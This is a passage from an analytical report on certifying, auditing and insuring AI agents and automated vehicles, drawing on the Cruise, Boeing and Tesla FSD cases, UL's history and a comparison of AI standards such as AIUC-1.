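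California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, and the company stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, and a second California regulator settled for $112,500. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report to influence the agency's investigation and agreed to pay another $500,000. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes this as a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

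Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the company. Fines of that size won't deter a company that expects its permit to be worth billions. The suspension cost Cruise far more, but the false report may not have been the main reason the service closed, since General Motors blamed the expense and the competition. The threat of suspension also works only if the regulator finds out about a false report. California's regulator found out because a second agency knew what had happened, which is a good reason to make companies send the same evidence to more than one agency.

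Heavy penalties could make companies say as little as possible and speak only through lawyers. Prosecutors try to prevent this by treating companies more leniently if they come forward. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that Cruise got credit for its internal investigation and cooperation. But Cruise cooperated after it had lost its permits, so the case doesn't show that the prospect of leniency makes a company more open right after a crash.

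The internal investigation also had a weakness, because Cruise paid the law firm that conducted it, Quinn Emanuel. The firm reported in January 2024 that the evidence didn't establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted that its own report to regulators was meant to influence their investigation, and the prosecutors' case cost it money, though the prosecutors and the law firm were addressing slightly different questions.

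Boeing's 737 MAX is a precedent where both the regulator and users lacked information. Boeing left the flight-control function behind the two crashes out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots didn't know it existed until after the first crash. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, so it had a reason to make the new aircraft seem as similar to the old one as possible. The Boeing employees who did much of the FAA's checking had to report problems that could cost their employer money. In 2021 Boeing agreed to a criminal penalty of $243.6 million for deceiving the FAA about the function. Three years later prosecutors said it had broken that agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance programme, so even a penalty a hundred times larger than Cruise's may not change how a company works.

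### Tesla's approval in Europe

The dispute over Tesla in Europe is about how much of the evidence for an approval the public should see. Nobody has shown that Tesla hid a crash from European regulators.

Tesla's driver-assistance system, until recently called Full Self-Driving, can steer, brake and change lanes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. EU rules allow hands-free systems like this only on highways, so Tesla needs an exemption for city streets. According to Traficom, the Finnish authority, an applicant must show that the system is at least as safe as current rules require. One national authority examines the system, can approve it for its own country, and then asks the rest of the EU to accept it. EU-wide acceptance requires the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

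The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of work, including over 3,000 hours of testing and more than 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe, compared the test cars with recent Teslas that lacked the system, and had its own experts review Tesla's statistics.

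That is a substantial examination, but outsiders can't tell what it found. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*, published in August, reports that RDW wouldn't say how it had judged the tests or release the related documents. RDW gave no data when it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April, or when it said "at least as safe" in June. The June claim is weaker but closer to the legal requirement.

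Tesla didn't answer Reuters' questions, so its reasons can only be inferred from its emails to RDW, in which it treated the material as commercially secret. In April 2025 a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a certain document, and wrote that Tesla couldn't provide more information until that was settled. RDW says it has a duty to protect manufacturers' information, and that it decides for itself what to withhold.

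Some secrecy is defensible, because competitors could use details of the software's design and a company that expects publication may tell the certifier less. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of AI companies see confidential material under strict conditions, perhaps only on the company's premises. The company's board and some regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted one. Financial auditors and computer security testers already work this way.

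However, a regulator whose approval a company needs doesn't have to accept the company's terms. If Tesla had refused to hand over a document, RDW could have refused to approve the system. RDW could also publish how often test drivers had to take over, on which kinds of road, and what takeover rate would have failed the system, without describing any of Tesla's software. Oliver Carsten, a transport safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped to shape European rules on automated driving, told Reuters he saw no reason to keep the details of the testing secret. RDW didn't explain how those details could expose trade secrets.

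Confidential access let RDW see a great deal, but everyone else still has to trust its judgement, as readers do when Anthropic or OpenAI redacts an assessor's report.

### What the other authorities could see

RDW gave national authorities in other countries some of its test information that the public didn't see, though Reuters couldn't establish exactly what. Authorities in six European countries, including Germany, Norway and Denmark, said they couldn't release it either. Norway's authority, which had reviewed data from the Dutch assessment, told drivers that Tesla's published statistics made the cars look safer than that data did.

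Tesla had used such statistics in its campaign for approval. Four days after the Dutch decision, it lobbied Swedish officials to approve the system before any regulator there had reviewed documentation, according to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Kirkham and Mannes report in *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* that Tesla claimed in its slides that the system could travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. For its own cars, Tesla had counted only crashes in which an airbag went off, while the American figure included much milder ones. It had also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older.

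RDW says it didn't rely on those figures. It also denies that Tesla misled it (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). RDW and the minister may both be right about the Dutch decision. But because the better evidence was secret, Tesla's statistics were the main numbers the public had, and Tesla drivers quoted them in emails urging regulators to approve the system.

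Tesla also sent regulators a European study, which seven traffic-safety researchers examined for Reuters. *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports their criticisms. The cars using the system had covered too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted behaviour such as honking, hard braking and failing to signal. Hard braking may be a sign of danger, but honking is a weak one. Tesla's professional drivers had supervised the system, while ordinary owners drove the cars in the comparison. All seven researchers said the study provided no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

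RDW's later figures don't settle that either. It reported that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) "without any relevant incidents", but didn't define "relevant". At the fatal crash rate used earlier for human drivers in American cities, ordinary cars would have a 72% chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash, and the chance would be higher on Dutch roads, which are safer. The record is reassuring about common, serious faults, but it isn't much evidence about deaths.

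The EU vote takes place in a closed committee. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an advocacy group, objects in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that outsiders have no formal chance to ask questions or give evidence. ETSC wants the EU to treat the decision as a major policy change because it could shape the rules for every carmaker.

Other countries' votes have had more effect than publicity. France initially said it would oppose the system because of concerns about speeding and inattentive drivers, and in September it announced its own tests. After pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened its monitoring of drivers. It also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving and now lets drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. On 4 December France said it would vote yes on the 15th, according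 to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). A rejection would cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given.

Some of this was honest disagreement, since RDW and the French ministry could differ over how much speeding to allow in the same car. But Tesla made the changes only after countries with enough votes to block approval had objected. This suggests that a second authority with real power is a better check on the first than a redacted summary.

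### A certifier with a bill to send

In Europe, a carmaker can choose which national authority to apply to, and it pays for the work. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes how this affected the review by RDW, the Dutch authority. In April 2025 Tesla called RDW's invoice of €365,000 for five months' work an "extremely high cost" and said it would withhold payment until it had an hour-by-hour account of what each employee had done. A week later an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority might reduce its effort. RDW also offered to watch some tests remotely, and an employee wrote that RDW didn't want to go too deeply into the technical details of Tesla's software updates.

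The invoice comes to about €9 for each Dutch car that now has the system, so Tesla could easily afford it. Its complaint mattered mainly because RDW would have to justify each further hour of scrutiny to the company it was scrutinizing. Five experts on regulating automated vehicles read the emails for Reuters and were concerned about RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with manufacturers is a routine part of its assessments and doesn't compromise their independence. The emails don't show that RDW skipped a necessary test, and it spent another year on the review. But because the results are secret, RDW can't easily prove that the pressure made no difference.

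The best evidence that how auditors are paid affects their verdicts comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a randomised experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories were assigned a random auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate ones. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

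The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the payment alone mattered. A measurement at a chimney is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a driver can retake control in time. Even so, RDW or an auditor of AI companies could copy most of the design. Applicants would pay into a fund, somebody else would choose the certifier, and a second team would repeat a random sample of tests.

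Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditing and the companies they audited, and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Their model is the American board that has inspected the auditors of listed companies since the Enron scandal. In 46% of the audits the board reviewed in 2023, the auditor lacked enough evidence for some part of its opinion. The board picks riskier audits to review, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Inspectors can catch poor audits, but two decades of inspection haven't ended them, perhaps because companies still choose and pay their auditors.

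### Gains from breaking the conditions

Operators often save time or money by using a system in ways that nobody has approved. The shop may avoid hiring staff by letting its refund agent handle euros before anyone has tested it with them. A driver who has paid for a system that does most of the driving wants to look at a phone or sleep. As the operator, the driver has the strongest reason to ignore the most important condition, which is to keep watching.

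In *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, Popa (2026) reports that an American congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The 43 videos show that the monitoring can fail, but we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many drivers stayed awake. RDW also says the American and European versions of the software aren't comparable.

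Regulators have mostly tried two remedies. One is to hold the operator responsible. Estonia approved Tesla's system because drivers keep legal responsibility, and Denmark's road authority says drivers who use it are fully responsible for obeying speed limits, according to Just Auto. This settles who is to blame, but a fine doesn't help when the driver has fallen asleep. It also lets the manufacturer sell a setting for driving above the limit while the customer is penalized for using it.

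The other option is to make the system enforce its own conditions. RDW says the European version of Tesla's system checks where the driver is looking, warns inattentive drivers and eventually switches itself off for a while. But the manufacturer designs these checks and knows that customers dislike them. In 2023 NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain a change that relaxed its controls on drivers' attention, because the change could lead drivers to supervise the system less well. That December Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the warnings. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the new warnings had also crashed. RDW now requires monthly instead of annual reports from Tesla, which should help it notice problems sooner if the reports include warnings and lapses of attention as well as crashes.

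### Looking for a reason not to pay

An insurer has good reason to set conditions. If it charges the shop less because the shop says an employee reviews every refund above $200, it shouldn't have to pay in full when that was untrue. Their interests conflict after a loss, when the insurer can save money by searching the application for mistakes it didn't look for while it was collecting the premium.

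In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel the cyber insurance policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but Travelers found that the company used it only for the firewall. The two sides agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed.

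Britain's Insurance Act 2015 provides a more proportionate remedy for such mistakes. If a business's wrong answer was neither deliberate nor reckless, and the insurer would have covered it at a higher price, the insurer can reduce the payout in proportion to the premium it lost. In the earlier example, strong safeguards cut the refund shop's premium from $162,500 to $121,875. Suppose the shop got that discount because it answered a question incorrectly by mistake, and then lost $400,000 to fraud. It had paid 75% of the right premium, so the insurer would owe 75% of the loss, or $300,000.

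The Act also limits what an insurer can do about a lapsed certificate. If the policy requires a yearly security audit and the shop completes it two months late, cover is normally suspended for those two months and then resumes. The insurer must still pay for a loss during the gap if the shop can show that the missing audit couldn't have made that loss more likely, for example if a customer slipped on a wet floor in the shop's warehouse.

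Insurers can object that applicants will take less care over their answers if a mistake costs them only part of a claim. But an applicant who lies deliberately can still lose the whole claim, and the insurer could check the important answers before selling the policy. Courts have decided relatively few cases under these rules, so it is hard to say how often the rules have changed the outcome. The rules also do little for an injured stranger, who had no say in the application. For self-driving cars, another British law therefore makes the insurer pay injured third parties even if the owner failed to install a safety update, and lets it recover the money from the owner afterwards.

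### Logs that become evidence

The refund firm needs a detailed log to find out why its agent paid a fraudster. A customer whose address the agent leaked would want the same log for her lawsuit, and the shop's insurer might use it to show that the employee spent four seconds approving each refund. The firm's lawyers may therefore advise it to record less, or to investigate without writing anything down.

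That advice is already common after cyberattacks. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a consultant's report on how hackers had stolen their data. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods later interviewed dozens of people who handle such incidents and found that lawyers often direct the investigation and tell technical experts not to write a report or recommend improvements, in case these end up in court. As a result, the victim, its insurer and other companies learn less from the attack.

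One remedy comes from aviation, where American pilots and controllers have been able since 1976 to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes. It receives about 100,000 reports a year, so people evidently trust it, although voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. Trout and colleagues want NIST to run a similar database for AI, along with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents.

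Removing names from reports may protect AI companies much less than pilots. Thousands of pilots fly the same kind of aircraft, but if only one company in Utah prescribes acne cream by AI, everyone will know whose mistake a report describes. Insurers could avoid part of this problem by pooling reports on claims they have already settled, when disclosure can no longer affect the case. American anaesthetists did this with malpractice claims from the 1980s. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to reduce deaths sharply and make insurance easier to get, though other improvements, such as better monitors, came in over the same period. Reports on settled claims also arrive years late, which matters more for AI than for anaesthetics. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that insurers make a technical report on the cause a condition of settling any large claim.

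Critics of protected reporting fear that it will hide evidence from the people who were hurt. American law handles this for transport accidents by separating facts from conclusions. People who sue for damages can use the facts gathered by the independent National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), but not its opinion of the probable cause. That leaves victims with the evidence and gives companies less reason to fight the investigation. A similar rule for AI could protect a firm's analysis of a failure but not the underlying log, which the law would also have to require the firm to keep.

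Since June 2026, the NTSB has been investigating a crash in Texas in which a Tesla that was reportedly driving itself hit a house and killed a woman. NHTSA can also compel answers. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that in July the agency sent Tesla a 24-part demand about crashes in poor visibility. The demand covered an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had earlier removed radar from its cars. ETSC points out that the EU has no equivalent of the NTSB. If a similar crash happened in a country that had accepted the Dutch approval, it isn't clear who would lead an independent investigation, or whether the other countries would be told the findings.

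## Can one standard or audit serve all four parties?

Some of these conflicts would matter less if engineers, operators, certifiers and insurers all accepted the same independent test. They largely do for electrical goods in the United States. A smoke alarm marked with "UL" in a circle has passed a test that its maker, the shops that sell it, building inspectors and fire insurers all recognise.

### How one mark came to serve everyone

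UL stands for Underwriters Laboratories. Its founder, William Henry Merrill, was a young electrical engineer who inspected the electrical installations at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago. He then opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional groups of fire insurers, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. His first test, on 24 March 1894, was of an insulating material meant not to burn (Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between UL Then and Now*).

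The insurers had an interest in this work because they paid for fire damage. The laboratory's findings gradually entered the rules for buildings. According to the encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, the laboratory helped the fire insurers' national board develop building codes after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. More recent standards have followed the same path. Trout and colleagues give the example of a device that cuts off the current when it detects an electric arc, which can start a fire. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and introduced a standard for it in 1996, and the US National Electrical Code required the device in 1999.

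One UL mark could serve the manufacturer, the householder, the city and the insurer because they all wanted products that would not cause a shock, a fire or an injury, and UL tested for those dangers. Its results were reliable because the next 10,000 irons from a factory would behave much like the one it tested. Another engineer could repeat the test and get the same result, and engineers could learn more about dangerous faults from every house fire. The mark was not easy to get. UL listed no flat iron until 1926, when it tested one with an automatic temperature control.

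### Software that changes every month

The refund agent has few of these advantages. The shop fears that it will pay out too much, customers fear that it will pay too little, and an insurer fears that every shop's agent will fail on the same day. The agent may answer the same question differently tomorrow. Fire behaves the same way after a test as before it, but fraudsters change their tactics.

The biggest difficulty is that the product keeps changing. Suppose, as before, that the small firm updates its agent every month and is 98% sure each time that it has added no serious fault. A three-year certificate would span 36 updates, and the firm could be only 48% sure that none of them had added a serious fault. If a test every three months reliably caught any such fault, the firm's confidence would not fall below 94% between tests.

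Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, at long intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a further review, and software would monitor continuously for smaller changes. This division of labour is sensible, but it produces a stream of findings with different expiry dates, which is much harder to convey on a product's packaging than a simple certification mark.

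UL Solutions, the successor to UL that now tests and certifies products, faces the same problem with UL 3115, its criteria for AI-based products. In the company's *Building Trust in AI* (2026), its chief scientist, Robert Slone, explains that a certificate applies to a specific version and use at one point in time, and that the company currently does this work entirely by reviewing documents. Merrill tested the insulation itself, whereas a document reviewer depends on what the applicant chose to measure and record.

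### Four standards and one invented answer

Trout and colleagues compare four sets of rules for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary American guidance and includes the seven characteristics discussed earlier. STAR for AI comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, and AIUC-1 comes from AIUC, the AI insurance firm.

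| | What it covers | Score needed to pass | How often it changes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | None | Probably every five years | The organisation that wants the certificate |
| NIST framework | How an organisation manages AI risk; no certificate | None | Every few years | Nobody pays for an audit, but users bear their own costs |
| STAR for AI | Mainly the security of systems built on language models | None | Unknown | Probably the applicant |
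| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent and the controls on it | Yes, according to Trout and colleagues | Every three months | The agent's vendor |

The differences are clearer for a single failure. Suppose a customer asks the refund agent whether she can return shoes she has worn once, and the agent invents a rule that gives her 90 days. According to Trout and colleagues, the four treat invented answers as follows:

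- **ISO/IEC 42001** never mentions them. The firm must define and document how it checks that its system works, but it decides what to check.
- **The NIST framework** has a supplement on generative AI that names them as a risk, under the term "confabulation", and recommends ways to measure and reduce them. A firm can ignore the advice.
- **STAR for AI** has a general control on checking outputs, which covers invented answers along with other invalid ones, but it doesn't prescribe how to prevent them.
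- **AIUC-1** has controls specifically for them, and certification depends on passing outside tests.

This makes AIUC-1 look the most useful to the shop, but three of the report's authors work for AIUC. They disclose this, and they applied the same criteria to all four and had other co-authors review the section for fairness. Readers can check the AIUC-1 column against the standard, because AIUC attached the July 2026 text to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally.

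The text of AIUC-1 largely supports the comparison. It calls for safeguards against invented answers, tests by outside experts at least every three months, and a plan for putting things right when such answers cost customers a substantial amount. The safeguards are less strict than the report's word "prescribe" suggests, because fact-checking tools and citations appear only as examples of what a firm might use. The testing requirement sets no maximum error rate. AIUC may apply one when it runs the tests, but a buyer who reads the requirement can't tell whether an agent that invents an answer in one conversation out of 200, or 5,000 in a million, would pass.

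Trout and colleagues also credit AIUC-1 with "robust guarantees for external stakeholders". AIUC itself is more cautious and says in its submission that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

Under the *Service Terms* (2026) of UL Solutions, a certifier, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit at least once a year for which the customer pays separately. The certificate covers the customer's management system, not any AI product or output. UL Solutions limits its liability to the fees the customer has paid. If the small firm paid $30,000 for a certificate and then lost $400,000 because the auditor had missed something, it could recover at most $30,000 from UL Solutions. An insurer takes on the risk of the loss itself, which is one reason it may want more evidence than a certificate provides.

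No single standard or audit is likely to suit all four parties. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to look to the NIST framework when judging whether a company took reasonable care, as they already do with NIST's cybersecurity guidance. Results from repeated tests would be more useful to an insurer, but the framework can only recommend such testing.

### A certificate for the refund agent

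Suppose the small firm gets an AIUC-1 certificate for its agent. AIUC's submission uses an unauthorised refund as an example. The agent should be able to use only approved tools, within limits on the number or value of transactions, and software should record every tool use. Outside testers then try to make the agent exceed its authority.

That is useful evidence for the shop, but it doesn't answer all of the shop's earlier questions. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional, so a certified agent may have no employee checking refunds above $200. The text calls for transaction caps but doesn't mention a running total for each order. Testers may or may not think to try two $150 refunds a week apart.

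The certificate may also cover a different agent from the one the shop uses. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser notes that the vendor decides which agent to submit, including its tools and data. If the vendor submitted a version that could only refund cards and the shop later switches on gift cards, the certificate won't show whether the agent handles them safely. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which tools and model versions the audit covered. They should also ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

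AIUC's submission lists changes that should make a company reassess an agent, including a new model, a new tool, a higher spending limit and a different group of customers. The company needn't repeat every test. If the shop raised the approval threshold from $200 to $500, the firm could retest payments without retesting whether the agent invents answers, as long as it could show that the change didn't affect the agent's answers.

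Small declines may not be caught. AIUC-1 gives a 10% shift in test performance as an example of a material change that needs formal approval. An update that cut the agent's accuracy from 95% to 90% would double its mistakes without reaching that level.

A supplier's unannounced update is a problem under ISO/IEC 42001 too. UL Solutions requires customers to report material changes, including changes to models and important suppliers, before putting them into use, and a customer that fails to do so can lose its certificate. The small firm can't report in advance a change that the model company didn't tell it about. If the shop's insurance policy depended on that certificate, the update could put the cover in doubt as well.

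A different concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. According to a Cloud Security Alliance page, its team also helps applicants fix their weaknesses before the tests. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders answer that losses on certified agents would hurt their insurance business.

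Insurers' money isn't a problem in itself. Insurers helped fund UL at its start, and they gained when there were fewer fires. AIUC has a similar incentive to the extent that it bears the cost of claims. If another insurer bore most of that cost and AIUC earned its money from fees and commissions, AIUC would lose much less by passing a system that should have failed.

### Share the records, not the verdict

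The four parties can share much of the evidence even if they can't share a standard. AIUC recommends keeping one consistent body of evidence and preparing a different package from it for each recipient. Three kinds of record are useful to everyone:

- **Test logs**, with the questions, the answers, the conditions and the score the firm had decided to accept beforehand.
- **Version records**, which identify the model, instructions, tools and permissions in use on any date.
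- **Incident reports**, in a common form that covers the source of the failure, its consequences, how long it took to notice, and what limited the damage. They should include near misses.

AIUC advises against relying on a model's written account of its reasoning, because the account may not match how the model reached its answer. Others can check a record of what the agent read, which tools it used, who approved the action and what happened next, which makes that record better evidence.

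Suppose that one Tuesday the agent tells 40 customers about its invented 90-day rule. Twenty-five of them return worn shoes, and the shop decides to honour the promise at an average cost of $90. The incident report shows a loss of $2,250 and a delay of nine hours before an employee noticed. The version record shows that the firm changed the agent's document search on Monday night. All four parties can use these facts, but each has to add something:

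| Party | What it adds | What it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Knowledge of causes | The new search skipped the page on worn shoes, and the agent filled the gap |
| Operator | A trial with its own products, customers and staff | Staff notice false promises on weekdays but not at weekends |
| Certifier | The legal criteria | Whether the promise binds the shop, and whether the firm's controls met the rules |
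| Insurer | Exposure and severity | Another 300 insured shops use the same search, and some of them sell $2,000 watches |

The engineer's explanation may be enough to prevent a repeat, but it doesn't establish whether the customers had a legal right to their money. The insurer's figures could reveal that a $2,250 nuisance is a serious concern, but not how to fix it. To help assess exposure, AIUC suggests recording the largest sum an agent can move, how fast it can move money, and how long people need to detect and reverse a mistake.

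Sharing a single test makes it more likely that all four parties will miss the same fault. Suppose the agent has a serious fault, and each party has a 60% chance of finding it through a separate check. All four will miss it about 3% of the time if the checks are independent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), but 40% of the time if they all rely on one check. AIUC warns that a small number of assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". The parties should therefore share the records, which are expensive to produce, but at least some of them should run their own tests and reach their own conclusions.

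### Should a private verifier's approval protect a company in court?

A certificate by itself offers limited protection against a lawsuit. American courts often judge negligence using the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. Under this test, a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose cost, *B*, was less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by its size, *L*.

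Suppose the refund agent has a 2% chance each year of leaking addresses, a leak would do customers $2 million of harm, and a $15,000 filter would prevent it. The expected harm is $40,000 a year, more than the filter costs, so leaving it out is negligent. A certificate doesn't change any of those numbers, although the audit records may help the firm defend itself.

Some proposals would give certificates more legal weight. Trout and colleagues describe one in which the government licenses private bodies called independent verification organisations. Each would write its own standard and audit AI products whose makers volunteer. If a product passed, the law would presume that the product's developer or operator had met their duty of care. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that did its job badly.

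Supporters can argue that this would raise standards. Private bodies can revise their tests every few months, while a legislature may take years to change a law. Companies that would otherwise avoid an audit would have a strong reason to volunteer for one. A clearer duty of care would also help insurers, since one unexpected ruling can make many policyholders liable at once.

The main danger is that verifiers will compete by being lenient. If one passes 60% of applicants and another passes 95%, and both approvals give the same legal protection, most companies will prefer the second. Zeltser writes that auditors' promises of "fast and easy" work have threatened the credibility of SOC 2, a common report on companies' security controls. Trout and colleagues also warn that a law could lock in a standard that has little to do with real risk or that companies can easily game.

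The presumption would disadvantage the people the product harms. A customer whose address the agent leaked would have to overcome it, perhaps by proving that the $15,000 filter was worth buying, even though the firm has most of the evidence.

Insurers could resist leniency by giving discounts only for approval from strict verifiers. They have good reason to do this for losses the shop bears itself, such as wrong refunds. They have less reason when the agent harms customers, because a presumption that defeats customers' lawsuits saves the liability insurer money even if the verifier was careless. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that how well insurers balance everyone's interests depends on how well liability law works.

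The "safe harbours" that Brundage and colleagues propose would instead protect good-faith auditing and safety research, provided that auditors follow established good practice. This gives companies no reason to seek a lenient audit, but also less reason to volunteer for one.

If a government does try licensed verifiers, it could limit the danger by requiring approved companies to report incidents and by comparing the records of the products each verifier has passed. It could also limit the legal protection to companies that hand over their logs to anyone who sues them. Without such conditions, the power to revoke a verifier's licence would be weak, because the government might not learn that the verifier was lenient until many people had been hurt.

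### Do certified systems cause fewer losses?

Nobody has yet shown convincingly that certified AI systems lead to lower losses than uncertified ones. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers reward companies that adopt a robust standard, but their case for standards includes no figures comparing the two, and neither does AIUC's submission. AIUC-1 and STAR for AI date only from 2025, so there has been little time to collect loss data.

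The argument therefore rests largely on electricity, where the evidence is encouraging but inconclusive. Trout and colleagues report that American home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, after the code began to require the arc-detecting device. That is a fall of about 27%, but much else changed over those 23 years, including the wiring and appliances in people's homes. Insurers did not always see progress, either. UL (2019) recounts that in 1922, 28 years after Merrill's first test, members of the fire insurers' national board were dismayed by fire losses despite all the work on prevention.

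Even if certified agents had fewer claims, certification might not be the reason. In the earlier insurance example, careful shops lost $40,000 a year on average and careless ones lost $160,000. If only the careful shops got certified, their losses would be 75% lower than those of uncertified shops even if certification had no effect.

An insurer could still use that result, because it only needs to know which shops will cost less to insure. A regulator considering compulsory certification would need to know whether certification makes careless shops safer.

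Insurers could test fairly cheaply whether certification reduces claims. One of them could offer to pay for certification at 200 similar shops, choose 100 at random to go first, and compare the two groups' claims over the following year. If shops averaged 20 claims a year, the 100 still waiting would make about 2,000. If certification prevented a fifth of claims, the certified shops would make about 1,600. That difference would be far too large to attribute to chance, unless a shared failure had hit one group harder.
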